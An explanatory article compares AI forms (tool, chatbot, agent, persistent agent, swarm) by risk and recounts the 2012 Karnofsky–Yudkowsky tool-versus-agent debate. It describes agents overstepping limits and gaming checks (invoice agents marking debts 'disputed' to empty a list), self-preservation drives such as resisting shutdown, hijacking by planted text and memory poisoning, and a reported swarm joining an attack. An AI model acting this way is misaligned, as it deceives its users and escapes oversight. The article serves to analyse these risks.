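# The form factor of AI: tool, chatbot, agent or swarm, and what it means for risk

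## What the form factor of an AI system is

The form factor of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the form in which people use an AI model. The same model can return a forecast at the press of a button, hold a conversation, carry out a week of office work, or run as several hundred copies that exchange messages. The phrase comes from computer hardware, where it means the size and layout of a device. People who study AI risk care about form factor because of an old argument that a system's form affects which accidents and abuses are plausible as much as the model's ability does. A 2012 dispute over "tool AI", a system that computes and displays results but leaves every action to a person, put the argument into roughly its present terms. The argument gained practical importance once companies began to sell systems that take actions themselves.

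### The model and the system around it

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, usually text, into an output, usually more text. It can't receive messages, track time or start running by itself, and it keeps no record of an exchange afterwards. Everything else a user meets is ordinary software built around the model, including the chat window, the store of past conversations and the connection to a calendar or a bank. If the system can take actions, this software includes a scaffold, which calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model picks and feeds back the results.

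A scaffold can be quite simple. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, infer from the first clumsy language-model agents of 2023 that a program that writes text may need surprisingly little added to it before it can act. If so, a system's risk can't be judged from the model alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can change their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on generality, but rate Claude, which had tools such as browser control, one step higher on the other three. Claude was also the better model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. More usefully, they say that a single model's profile "may vary hugely" with its tools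 and environment.

### One job in five forms

Suppose a company wants a model to deal with its late invoices.

As a tool, the system gives an accounts clerk a list of overdue invoices, ranked by how likely each customer is to pay. The clerk decides what to do about each invoice.

A chatbot is a model that developers have trained to play the role of an assistant, and people use it through conversation. When a clerk asks about a customer whose payment is ninety days late, for example, the chatbot might recommend a firm letter and draft one. A wrong amount in the draft would reach the customer only if the clerk sent the letter.

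An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human input between them. For example, a clerk types "get the late invoices paid" and goes to lunch. The agent opens the ledger, matches payments to invoices, emails forty customers and offers two of them a payment plan, though nobody had mentioned payment plans.

A persistent agent retains its memory and keeps running between requests, so the clerk doesn't have to type anything. Every hour it checks the inbox and sends reminders to customers who are late paying. One morning an email arrives, apparently from the finance director, announcing a new bank account for customer payments. The agent saves the account number in its notes and includes it in the following week's reminders.

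A swarm is a set of many agents that share information or divide up work, whether or not anyone planned it. Suppose the company starts three hundred agents, one per customer, with a shared notes file. One agent finds that marking an invoice "disputed" removes it from the late list, and records this in the file. The other agents read the note and do the same, so by noon the late list is empty even though no one has paid.

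These terms are not precisely defined. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older line of research in which a swarm consists of many simple agents, like ants, whose joint behaviour goes beyond anything the individual agents reason about. The invoice agents, by contrast, are not simple. "Agent" is even less precise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that his field has for decades "viewed all systems as agents", some of them very simple. Toner and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree instead of drawing a dividing line. A single product can also fit more than one category. The same ChatGPT window can now answer questions and act on websites, and users may not anticipate which of these a request will trigger.

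### Six properties

It is safer to describe an AI system by its properties than by its label. Six properties matter most: who starts it, whether it acts or only reports, what it has access to, how long it runs and remembers, how many instances communicate, and who can stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of how real products differ on these properties. It covers thirty widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. It is based on public documents and letters to developers, not on tests, so its counts show what companies disclose.

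A chatbot waits for its user to send a message. Six of the thirty products can instead start on an event, such as a new email or a change in a database, and run the task with no person involved. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, also starts on a timer. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this "heartbeat", which wakes the agent at intervals to check its sources. By default, the user isn't shown runs that raise no alert.

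If a system only reports, a person decides whether to act on its output. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often do harm when somebody acts on what they produce, for instance by running malicious code, whereas an agent can break into a website directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, treats the ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

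How much that ability matters depends on what the system can access. An invoice agent can do little damage with a read-only copy of the ledger but a great deal with the company's banking password. HubSpot's business agents work mostly inside a customer's own databases, which limits their outside effects. OpenClaw has far broader access. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), it runs on its owner's machine with full system access and connects to email and financial platforms.

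Memory likewise belongs to the system more than to the model. OpenClaw loads files into the model's context at every session, and the agent rewrites those files as it works. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that without lasting memory a language model has severe trouble pursuing long-term goals, so adding a few text files can change what kind of agent the system is.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. A thousand instances are separate agents if they cannot exchange anything, but a shared folder is enough to connect them. Even separate instances are not independent, as the arithmetic below shows.

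Twenty of the thirty products have a documented way to pause or halt a run, and four that run autonomously have none documented. On some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent at once. With five products the user cannot easily intervene before the task ends.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute sets out ten principles for managing agents, and several closely match these properties. "Least privilege" is about access, "interruptibility" is about stopping, and "multi-agent stability" is about instances that interact.

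### Which risks go with which form

For each form, the table lists the risks that it makes more plausible than the form above it does. The risks of the forms above mostly still apply, since a swarm can consist of persistent agents and an agent can still give bad advice.

| Form | What it adds | Risks it makes more plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A result for a person to act on | Misuse by its operator; misplaced trust in a wrong result |
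| Chatbot | Advice on almost anything, in fluent prose | Misuse by the general public; misplaced trust in the adviser |
| Agent | Actions, and outside text read along the way | Hijacking by hostile text; unauthorised action; misuse that needs less human labour |
| Persistent agent | Runs that no one requested; lasting memory | Hijacking that outlives the session; survival after shutdown |
| Swarm | Information passing between instances | Collective failure; hijacking and unauthorised action that spread |

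Misuse means that a person uses the system to cause harm, and misplaced trust means that a person relies on an output they shouldn't trust. Both can happen even if the system only produces text for someone to read. Hijacking requires a system that takes in material from strangers. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. This can also happen to a chatbot when someone pastes in a document, but then it usually causes harm only if the person reading the reply acts on it.

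Memory makes hijacking harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues built a private replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seeded it with false claims about software security, finance and academic references, and let OpenClaw agents come across them during background runs. The false claims misled the agents in up to 61% of cases within the same session. Through routine saving, the agents stored the claims in long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and the claims influenced later sessions at rates of up to 76%. These figures come from the worst conditions tested, on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Still, the posts contained only plausible falsehoods, with no hidden commands, much like the email about the new bank account.

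Unauthorised action is any step that the people responsible did not permit, such as writing off a debt. Survival after shutdown can result from a simple oversight. Closing a chat window ends the chat, but to stop the persistent invoice agent, somebody must find its timer, its saved notes and every password it holds. Collective failure is a failure of the group that does not start with a failure in any one member. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists groupthink and agents reinforcing one another's false statements among the weaknesses of swarms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and warns that populations of agents can acquire capabilities or goals that no single agent has.

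### Form factor and goal-directedness

None of this settles how hard a system pushes towards an outcome. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing something about, and it can vary while the form stays fixed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure one version of it, the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

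(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the system's abilities − random performance).

A system that uses its full ability scores 1 even if it is weak, while a strong system scores less if it uses only part of its ability. For example, if random choices would produce a 15 cm tower and the model's full ability would produce an 18 cm one, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores two thirds.

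The team turned eight models into agents that stacked virtual blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, although they could measure well when that was the whole task. So these systems had the form of an agent without much of the goal-directedness the word suggests. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between having the form of an agent and being goal-directed still applies.

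A system can also be goal-directed but have little ability to act. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, pursues the single aim of winning through long sequences of moves, but it acts only on the board. A hypothetical invoice chatbot that had learned in training to maximise payments could not send anything, but it might word its advice so that the clerk threatened customers who had a fair complaint. *Simulators vs Agents*, an introduction to a series of essays, adds that a language model may imitate a character who has goals without being goal-directed itself, which makes goal-directedness harder to locate.

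Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI using unsafe means to reach a longer-term end. Whether the AI can use such means depends on its form factor, specifically what it can access, how much time it has, and whether a person has to approve the step.

### From one run to 1,200

Numbers matter as well. Suppose that each run of the invoice agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious unauthorised act. The figure is invented, but it is the sort of rate that a company might shrug at. One run then passes without incident with probability 0.999. If runs are independent, n of them all pass with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one serious act is

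1 − (1 − p)^n, with p = 0.001.

This gives 0.1% for one run, 9.5% for a hundred runs and about 70% for 1,200 runs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, when 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same small model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of about 0.9 between the errors of two copies on estimation questions, so averaging the answers of thirty copies helps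 about as much as averaging those of 1.1 independent ones.

What this does to the 70% is easiest to see in a simple model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026): with probability ρ all copies share one outcome, and otherwise they are independent. The chance of at least one serious act becomes

ρp + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − p)^n].

With ρ at 0.9 and 1,200 runs, the chance of at least one serious act is about 7%, a tenth of the earlier figure. But the expected number of serious acts is 1.2 in either case, so when correlated acts do occur, many occur together. The probability that all 1,200 copies go wrong together is about 1 in 1,100, whereas it would be practically zero if the runs were independent. Nobody has measured ρ for unauthorised acts, and the value of 0.9 comes from much more mundane mistakes. ρ probably also depends on the situation. In the estimation study, the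 copies' errors were nearly uncorrelated once the error they shared on each question was subtracted. This suggests that three hundred agents facing one faulty ledger will fail together far more often than three hundred facing different customers.

Correlation also weakens the obvious safeguard of having a second agent check the first. If two independent agents each fail one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail about 9.5 times in a hundred, so the checker would catch very few of the first agent's failures. Using a different model as the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but this only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models also share errors, and that more accurate models share more of them. Nearly all of the thirty products in Staufer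 and colleagues' index run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

The formula also requires p to stay the same from run to run, but when agents in a swarm communicate, one agent's discovery can raise p for all the rest. When the first invoice agent wrote down the "disputed" trick, the other 299 no longer had to find it.

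## Tool or agent: the argument of 2008 to 2016

Between 2008 and 2016 a small circle of researchers, donors and essayists argued about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to be an agent. AGI means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people can. Nothing like it existed, so the participants reasoned from definitions, imaginary programs a few lines long and comparisons with everyday software.

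### AI with goals, and AI in a box

Agency entered the discussion through *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". In a talk on the same subject, posted on his website (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Stephen Omohundro added that such a system would come under the same pressures whatever its goal or design, whether it was a neural network or a theorem prover.

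Omohundro's example was a machine whose only goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play while switched off, so resisting being switched off serves its goal. More computing power would improve its play, so breaking into other computers and copying itself onto them does too. Omohundro compared such a machine to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He called these aims drives. Nobody has to program them, because they follow from almost any goal once a system can foresee the consequences of its actions.

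Omohundro's reasoning depends on every part of the definition. A program that ranks chess moves and prints the ranking has no way to resist being switched off, and nothing in his argument implies that it would have a motive to do so. He made a good argument about how AI would behave if it were built as an agent, but gave no evidence that people would build it that way.

One way to break the chain is to stop the AI from acting. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, because they pictured it as a confined agent with its own goals and one channel to the outside. An answer is itself an action if somebody acts on it. An oracle that scores a point for every correct prediction could predict a run on a bank, and the published prediction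 could cause the run. It might also score well by steering its users towards easy questions.

Later designs tried to keep an oracle from using its answers to influence the world. A "counterfactual" oracle picks its answer as if nobody would read it, which removes the reward for a self-fulfilling prophecy. A "low-bandwidth" oracle can give only very limited answers, such as a choice from a short list, which leaves little room for persuasion.

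### Karnofsky's case for tools

By 2011, donors were asking Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about the Singularity Institute. This small organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would stay safe for people however powerful it became. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one part of it, his complaint that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

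Karnofsky started from Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no single quantity that the program as a whole maximised, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He thought nearly all software worked like this or could be made to. IBM's Watson spoke its own answers on the quiz show Jeopardy!, which put it in "agent mode", but the same program could instead list its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

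He then put the difference into a scheme of two steps:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data.
2. In a tool, show a person that action, its likely consequences and the best alternatives. In an agent, carry the action out.

The first step is the same for a tool and an agent. If programmers can write it separately, they can follow it with either second step, and Karnofsky thought they could separate it in most or all modern software. The tool's second step contains no instruction to maximise anything. A tool might misread a question and put the wrong option at the top of its list, but he saw no reason to expect it to display the list in a deliberately deceptive way.

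This is also why he refused to call his proposal an oracle. The institute's writers had described an oracle as either a hostile agent in a box or an agent with a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome) designed so well that it "wished" to be helpful. He thought building the second kind would be about as hard as building a Friendly AI. A tool was neither kind of agent, because it had no wishes to design correctly or contain.

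He concluded that a tool-AGI could be extraordinarily useful at far less risk, and might help people work out how to build a safe agent if they still wanted one. He also thought tool-AGI ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because software had nearly always worked that way. He suspected that intelligence by its nature involves listing and scoring actions before taking one, though he said he wasn't highly confident.

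Karnofsky had already answered some objections. Some people told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a process must end in an agent. He replied that programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. Others said that a tool would need to gather data, which is an action. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more if that would help. He added that, over time, people could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. He conceded more with that last point than he seems to have noticed, for reasons explained below in the discussion of the race for power.

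### A nine-line program and what it leaves out

Karnofsky had worked much of this out a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published a call and six weeks of emails. In one email Karnofsky sketched the "Google Maps AGI" as a program. With shorter names and tidier layout, it runs:

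```
goal = understand(request)
best_score = 0
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Changing the last line to `execute(best_action)` turns the tool into an agent. Tallinn saw that nobody needs to edit the program, because someone could write a second, trivial "master" program that puts a question to the tool, carries out the answer and repeats. In his example, the master program keeps asking which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them. When he asked whether Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was easy, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", since a program that only sends packets may achieve less than a person with money and a body. Today's scaffolds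 are master programs in Tallinn's sense.

A tool might even suggest that its owner run it as an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing the owner has, so the best plan may well be to run it as an agent. This plan could rank first without any deception, and the owner could still refuse it, but that would mean rejecting the plan with the highest score.

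Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied to Karnofsky in June 2012. He criticized the program's contents more than its last line. He called four parts of it "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they worked: the understanding of what the user wants (`understand`), the model of the world behind the predictions (`predict`), the search for a good plan (the loop), and the explanation to the user (`report`).

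Karnofsky thought that only `predict` had to exceed what people and computers could already do. Tallinn worried about that function, and called it a rug with all the problems swept under it. He asked what the system would do with a very hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what would stop it from grabbing more computers to find the answer. Karnofsky replied that a prediction is only a calculation, and that a computer can work out the results of an action without performing it, just as people do. That seems right for a fixed calculation on fixed hardware, but it is little help in judging a `predict` function that has to plan its own research.

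The loop pushes the design in that direction. It is supposed to try every possible action, but even Google Maps doesn't try every route, because there are too many. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much a real search may need. By his account, it took computer scientists thirty years to prove that some positions need twenty moves and then to write a program that solves any position in twenty or fewer. Running ordinary human planning faster would not achieve this. A system that beats people at such problems must do original research and write new code, so the loop is much more complex than it looks. The plan it returns will depend on which plans the search generates most easily, as well as on the user's goal.

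This point still holds, but it shows only that a useful tool-AGI would need a powerful search inside it, not that the search would reach outside the program. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have proved that any particular failure would happen.

### Explaining a plan that nobody can check

Yudkowsky's best argument was about `report`, the line that looks most harmless. Suppose that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The true answer is a tree of billions of positions. Or suppose that a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures a cancer. The doctors can't work out whether the protein will fold as the tool predicts. Karnofsky's scheme relies on a person to judge the plan before it is carried out, but if that person can't follow the plan, their approval is only a formality.

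A short explanation must also leave things out, and the program has to select what to include. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that accounts for the value people place on music will report that loss, but building such a program brings back the problem of understanding human wishes. A report that lists every physical consequence instead would be too long for anyone to finish. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection made the same complaint with a joke about a program whose user asks for peace on earth. The screen says to press Enter, and two years later there is sunshine and the sound of crickets, apparently because no people are left.

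The cancer example is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can make the protein and test it without understanding the tool's reasoning. Some answers are easy to check even when they are very hard to find. The objection still holds for plans that people can try only once, or whose harm appears late, such as an economic policy or a change to the tool's own code. I know of no reply from 2012 that offers more than the hope that the tool would display its plans well.

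The most memorable example came from a commenter, and Yudkowsky adopted it. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system answers that the patient will inevitably die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

The fatal report could happen only if the system chose its words by their predicted effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool finds the best action first and then displays it by a fixed method, so the example doesn't apply to his design as he described it. It does apply, in exaggerated form, to any design in which the system also optimises the explanation, and good explanations of difficult plans may require that. Developers later trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards whatever wording the raters like. Gwern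 Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that raters easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong.

Yudkowsky also disputed the prediction that AGI would arrive as a tool. He pointed out that most software acts without asking, as when a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, or a trading program places orders within microseconds. People notice the software that offers them suggestions because it is the part they see. Karnofsky had written that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky's examples are evidence against "usually" but not against "can", and a badly chosen fuel mixture isn't catastrophic, so they don't refute Karnofsky's claim about safety. They do weaken his "default picture", which was a claim about what people would build, and on that point Yudkowsky had the stronger argument.

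His remaining points concerned the institute more than AI. He wrote that Friendly AI specialists would be useful whichever design won, since tools and agents need similar internal machinery. He also argued that it was unfair to blame the institute for not discussing tools when neither John McCarthy nor Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had thought them the obvious solution. Both points are reasonable, but neither bears much on which form is safer. When people tried to judge the dispute in 2023, after chatbots had arrived, one verdict was that both sides had been fairly wrong.

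### Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the options names that are still used. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. A tool, as in Karnofsky's proposal, is software without goals of its own. In the late-invoice example, someone might ask an oracle which customers will pay, order a genie to collect the March debts, or put a sovereign in charge of keeping the company solvent indefinitely.

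The first three differ in how much the system does before a person speaks again, so they form a rough scale. The tool differs from them in another way, because it has no goals. Bostrom doubted that this difference would last. In passages that Branwen quotes, Bostrom describes programmers who specify only what counts as success and leave the software to find a solution. A simple search is fairly harmless, but software doing a sophisticated search may have to plan it, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. That plan could begin with acquiring more hardware and "the elimination of potential interrupters", meaning people.

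Because agent-like behaviour might emerge from the search anyway, Bostrom advised designers to build an agent deliberately, so that they could at least see which criteria governed it. The argument is weakest where it moves from making such a plan to carrying it out. A search program with no network access can generate a plan to buy computers without buying any. Bostrom's warning is convincing where the search already controls real resources, so it is partly a warning about access. In one respect, he also worried more about the motives of the oracle's owner than about those of the oracle, because even an oracle that worked perfectly would give enormous power to whoever asked the questions.

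### Why people would pay for agents

In a 2016 essay, Branwen accepted for the sake of argument that tools might be safer, and asked whether they could compete with agents. The first half of the answer is economic. People want to be at their destination, not to get advice about the route. An investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that expires in a few microseconds.

A person in the loop also slows the process down, and this delay takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to argue this. If a step that can't be sped up takes a fraction h of the total time, improving everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If human approval takes half the time in a trading system, for example, improving the rest can at most double its speed.

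In the earlier invoice example, suppose the model needs nine minutes to prepare a batch and the clerk needs one minute to approve it (the figures are invented). Removing the clerk would save a tenth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If the model becomes a hundred times faster, preparation takes 5.4 seconds and approval still takes sixty, so removing the clerk makes the process about twelve times faster. The incentive to remove the clerk is then much stronger, even though nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

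People may not add much accuracy either. In "advanced chess", where people team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 the results increasingly depended on human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

The best objection to this argument is that Amdahl's law measures speed and leaves out the cost of errors. If a check costs c and has probability q of catching an error that would cost L, it pays for itself whenever qL is greater than c. If a clerk's check costs £1 and one check in a thousand stops a bad action, the clerk is worth keeping when a bad action would cost more than £1,000. By that rule, a company would let an agent send reminders on its own but have a person approve large transfers. High-frequency trading,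 Branwen's favourite case, fits this pattern. Firms give their trading programs great autonomy over a narrow set of permitted actions, so the programs do more than advise but can't act without limits.

Branwen would reply that q doesn't stay constant. Reviewers who approve a thousand good suggestions lose the skill and attention to catch the bad one, and may introduce errors themselves. Branwen also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change, but insists that the pressure never goes away. The economic half of the argument is therefore convincing about the direction of change, but much less so about where it ends. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow services would still win in the market, but from 2023 the large AI companies put their effort into selling agents.

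### Whether choosing makes a system more capable

The second half of the essay is more original. Yudkowsky had written that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky had found the remark vague, and Branwen supplied the detail. Learning and reasoning involve constant choices about what to look at, how long to compute, which examples to study and which experiment to run next. A system that makes these choices well will learn more from the same resources than one that uses whatever it is given.

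A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose that a machine part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find the threshold to within one degree. If the engineer tests at random temperatures, it will take roughly a thousand tests before two fall close enough on either side of the threshold. If the engineer chooses each temperature, starting at 500 and moving to 250 or 750 depending on the result, each test halves the range and ten are enough. In general, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. Few real problems are this tidy, and the gain is usually smaller.

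AlphaGo provided a newer example in 2016. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which is the kind of learning a tool does. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human record contained, and improved from professional to superhuman strength. A system that learns only from records has blind spots in situations the records don't cover. For example, Go programs trained only on human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no serious player had tried them.

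Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only communicate, in which case it is a tool. The proof is valid for the best possible systems, but it assumes, as Branwen says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It doesn't show which one a company with a fixed budget should build.

A more damaging objection is that the essay uses "action" for two very different things. When a network decides which part of an image to examine, or a training program selects its next batch of examples, nothing happens outside the computer. A developer could allow all of these choices and still require a person to approve every email and payment. Most of Branwen's examples are of this internal kind, so they show that capable systems will make many choices, but not that they will act in the world without permission.

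The history of language models also counts against the second half, at least in part. Their developers got a great deal of general ability from training them to predict a fixed body of text, with no exploration by the model. But Branwen later added a note to the essay pointing out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could play the part of an agent after training only on text, because text is full of people pursuing goals. So a tool's kind of training had produced some of an agent's behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, adds to Yudkowsky's side the argument that engineers who train AIs to be more effective tend to get AIs that are more driven, whether they want that or not.

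Finally, Branwen challenges Karnofsky's example, Google Maps. Google runs experiments on its users to increase web traffic and advertising revenue. Millions of drivers follow the app's directions, which changes road traffic, and that feeds back into the app. Branwen suggests that Google Maps, taken together with the company and the drivers, is a "secret agent" with a hidden objective. This stretches the word "agent", and drivers can still ignore the directions. But it exposes an assumption in Karnofsky's example, that one can judge the software by looking at a single user and a single route.

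### The race for power

Karnofsky had foreseen one reason why people might build agents even if tools were safer. Some of the institute's supporters had told him that teams would do it to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. He was willing to grant this, but thought it counted against the institute. He argued that anyone who released an AGI as an agent to win a race would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and wouldn't slow the project down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He therefore thought the sensible response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

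In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky also called a tool-AGI enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Its first unscrupulous owner could ask it for superweapons and take control of the world, even with a person approving every step. Tallinn raised another concern, that competing groups would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but didn't find it very relevant.

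Karnofsky pictured one greedy programmer making a reckless decision to launch an agent. Branwen described companies dropping their reviewers one at a time, each time for a defensible reason. Karnofsky himself had suggested that people could let a tool skip review steps that had proved reliable. A tool that skips enough steps becomes an agent, without anyone having ignored conventional wisdom. This also weakens Karnofsky's inference about safety research, because cautious companies that arrive at agents gradually are the kind of builders who might use such research.

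By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about much of this. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarizes the changes, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. The largest change was in his view of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers ignored the institute because they knew a strong argument against it, and his best guess was that the argument had to do with tools and agents. When *Superintelligence* came out, he didn't see any of them make that argument. That is a fair reason to stop assuming the experts had an unspoken rebuttal, but it is little evidence about whether the distinction between tools and agents is sound.

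His technical reasons were better. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning made it extremely hard to see why a program had reached its answer, and his tool relied on people being able to see this. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

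Dario Amodei, who was also on the 2011 call, told Tallinn that concepts such as friendly and unfriendly AI most likely wouldn't apply to what happened. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, which sells AI agents. Karnofsky now works there too, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

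## Chatbots reset expectations, 2020 to 2023

While people argued about tools and agents, the most general AI systems yet built came from work on predicting text. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT, a successor with a chat interface, in November 2022.

### How a text predictor became an assistant

A language model learns most of what it knows from a single exercise. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next:

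P(next token | all the tokens so far).

Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To produce text, ordinary software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and calls the model again.

To predict text well, a language model needs more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model cannot continue reliably unless it can multiply. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his former colleague has applied for, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants.

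But a model that only predicts text doesn't follow instructions. Even a recent Claude model, when asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, continued the text with the settings of a programmer's notebook file, as if the request were a line in that file.

One remedy was to put example conversations before the user's first message. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* because they wanted a general assistant on which to study safety. Two of them wrote fourteen imaginary conversations between a person and a helpful AI, about 4,600 words in all, so the model's most likely continuation was another conversation of the same kind. Players of the text game AI Dungeon had already tried short prompts like this, but the Anthropic team measured the prompt's effects. None of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant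 refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because that suited the assistant's character.

The team also trained the model to behave much the same without the prompt as with it. They doubted that prompts would be enough. A model that imitates an honest person may still imply that it can book a flight, because the people in its training text could book one.

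Developers therefore added training on human ratings. A rater sees two replies and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to give each reply a score s, usually on the assumption that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If reply A scores one point higher, raters would pick it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way.

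### Why it fitted neither side

Karnofsky's tool was supposed to score possible actions and show the user a ranked list. A chatbot generates one plausible reply, with no list of rejected options for anyone to inspect. If the user asks why it gave that reply, it generates more text, which may not describe how it arrived at the reply.

The early chatbots did not resemble Omohundro's chess machine. They kept nothing from one conversation to the next, and next-token training did not reward them for influencing what happened afterwards. The same model would argue for a policy and then against it. It could explain how to take over a company, but showed no sign of wanting to do so. Yudkowsky and Branwen had expected great generality to come with planning and choice, but these chatbots were quite general and had no evident lasting goal.

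### The simulator view

One explanation treats the network as a simulator and the helpful assistant as one of many characters it can generate. The pseudonymous writer janus set this out in September 2022, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed it. On this view, a character may scheme, fall in love or fear death, as characters in novels do, without the network having any such aim.

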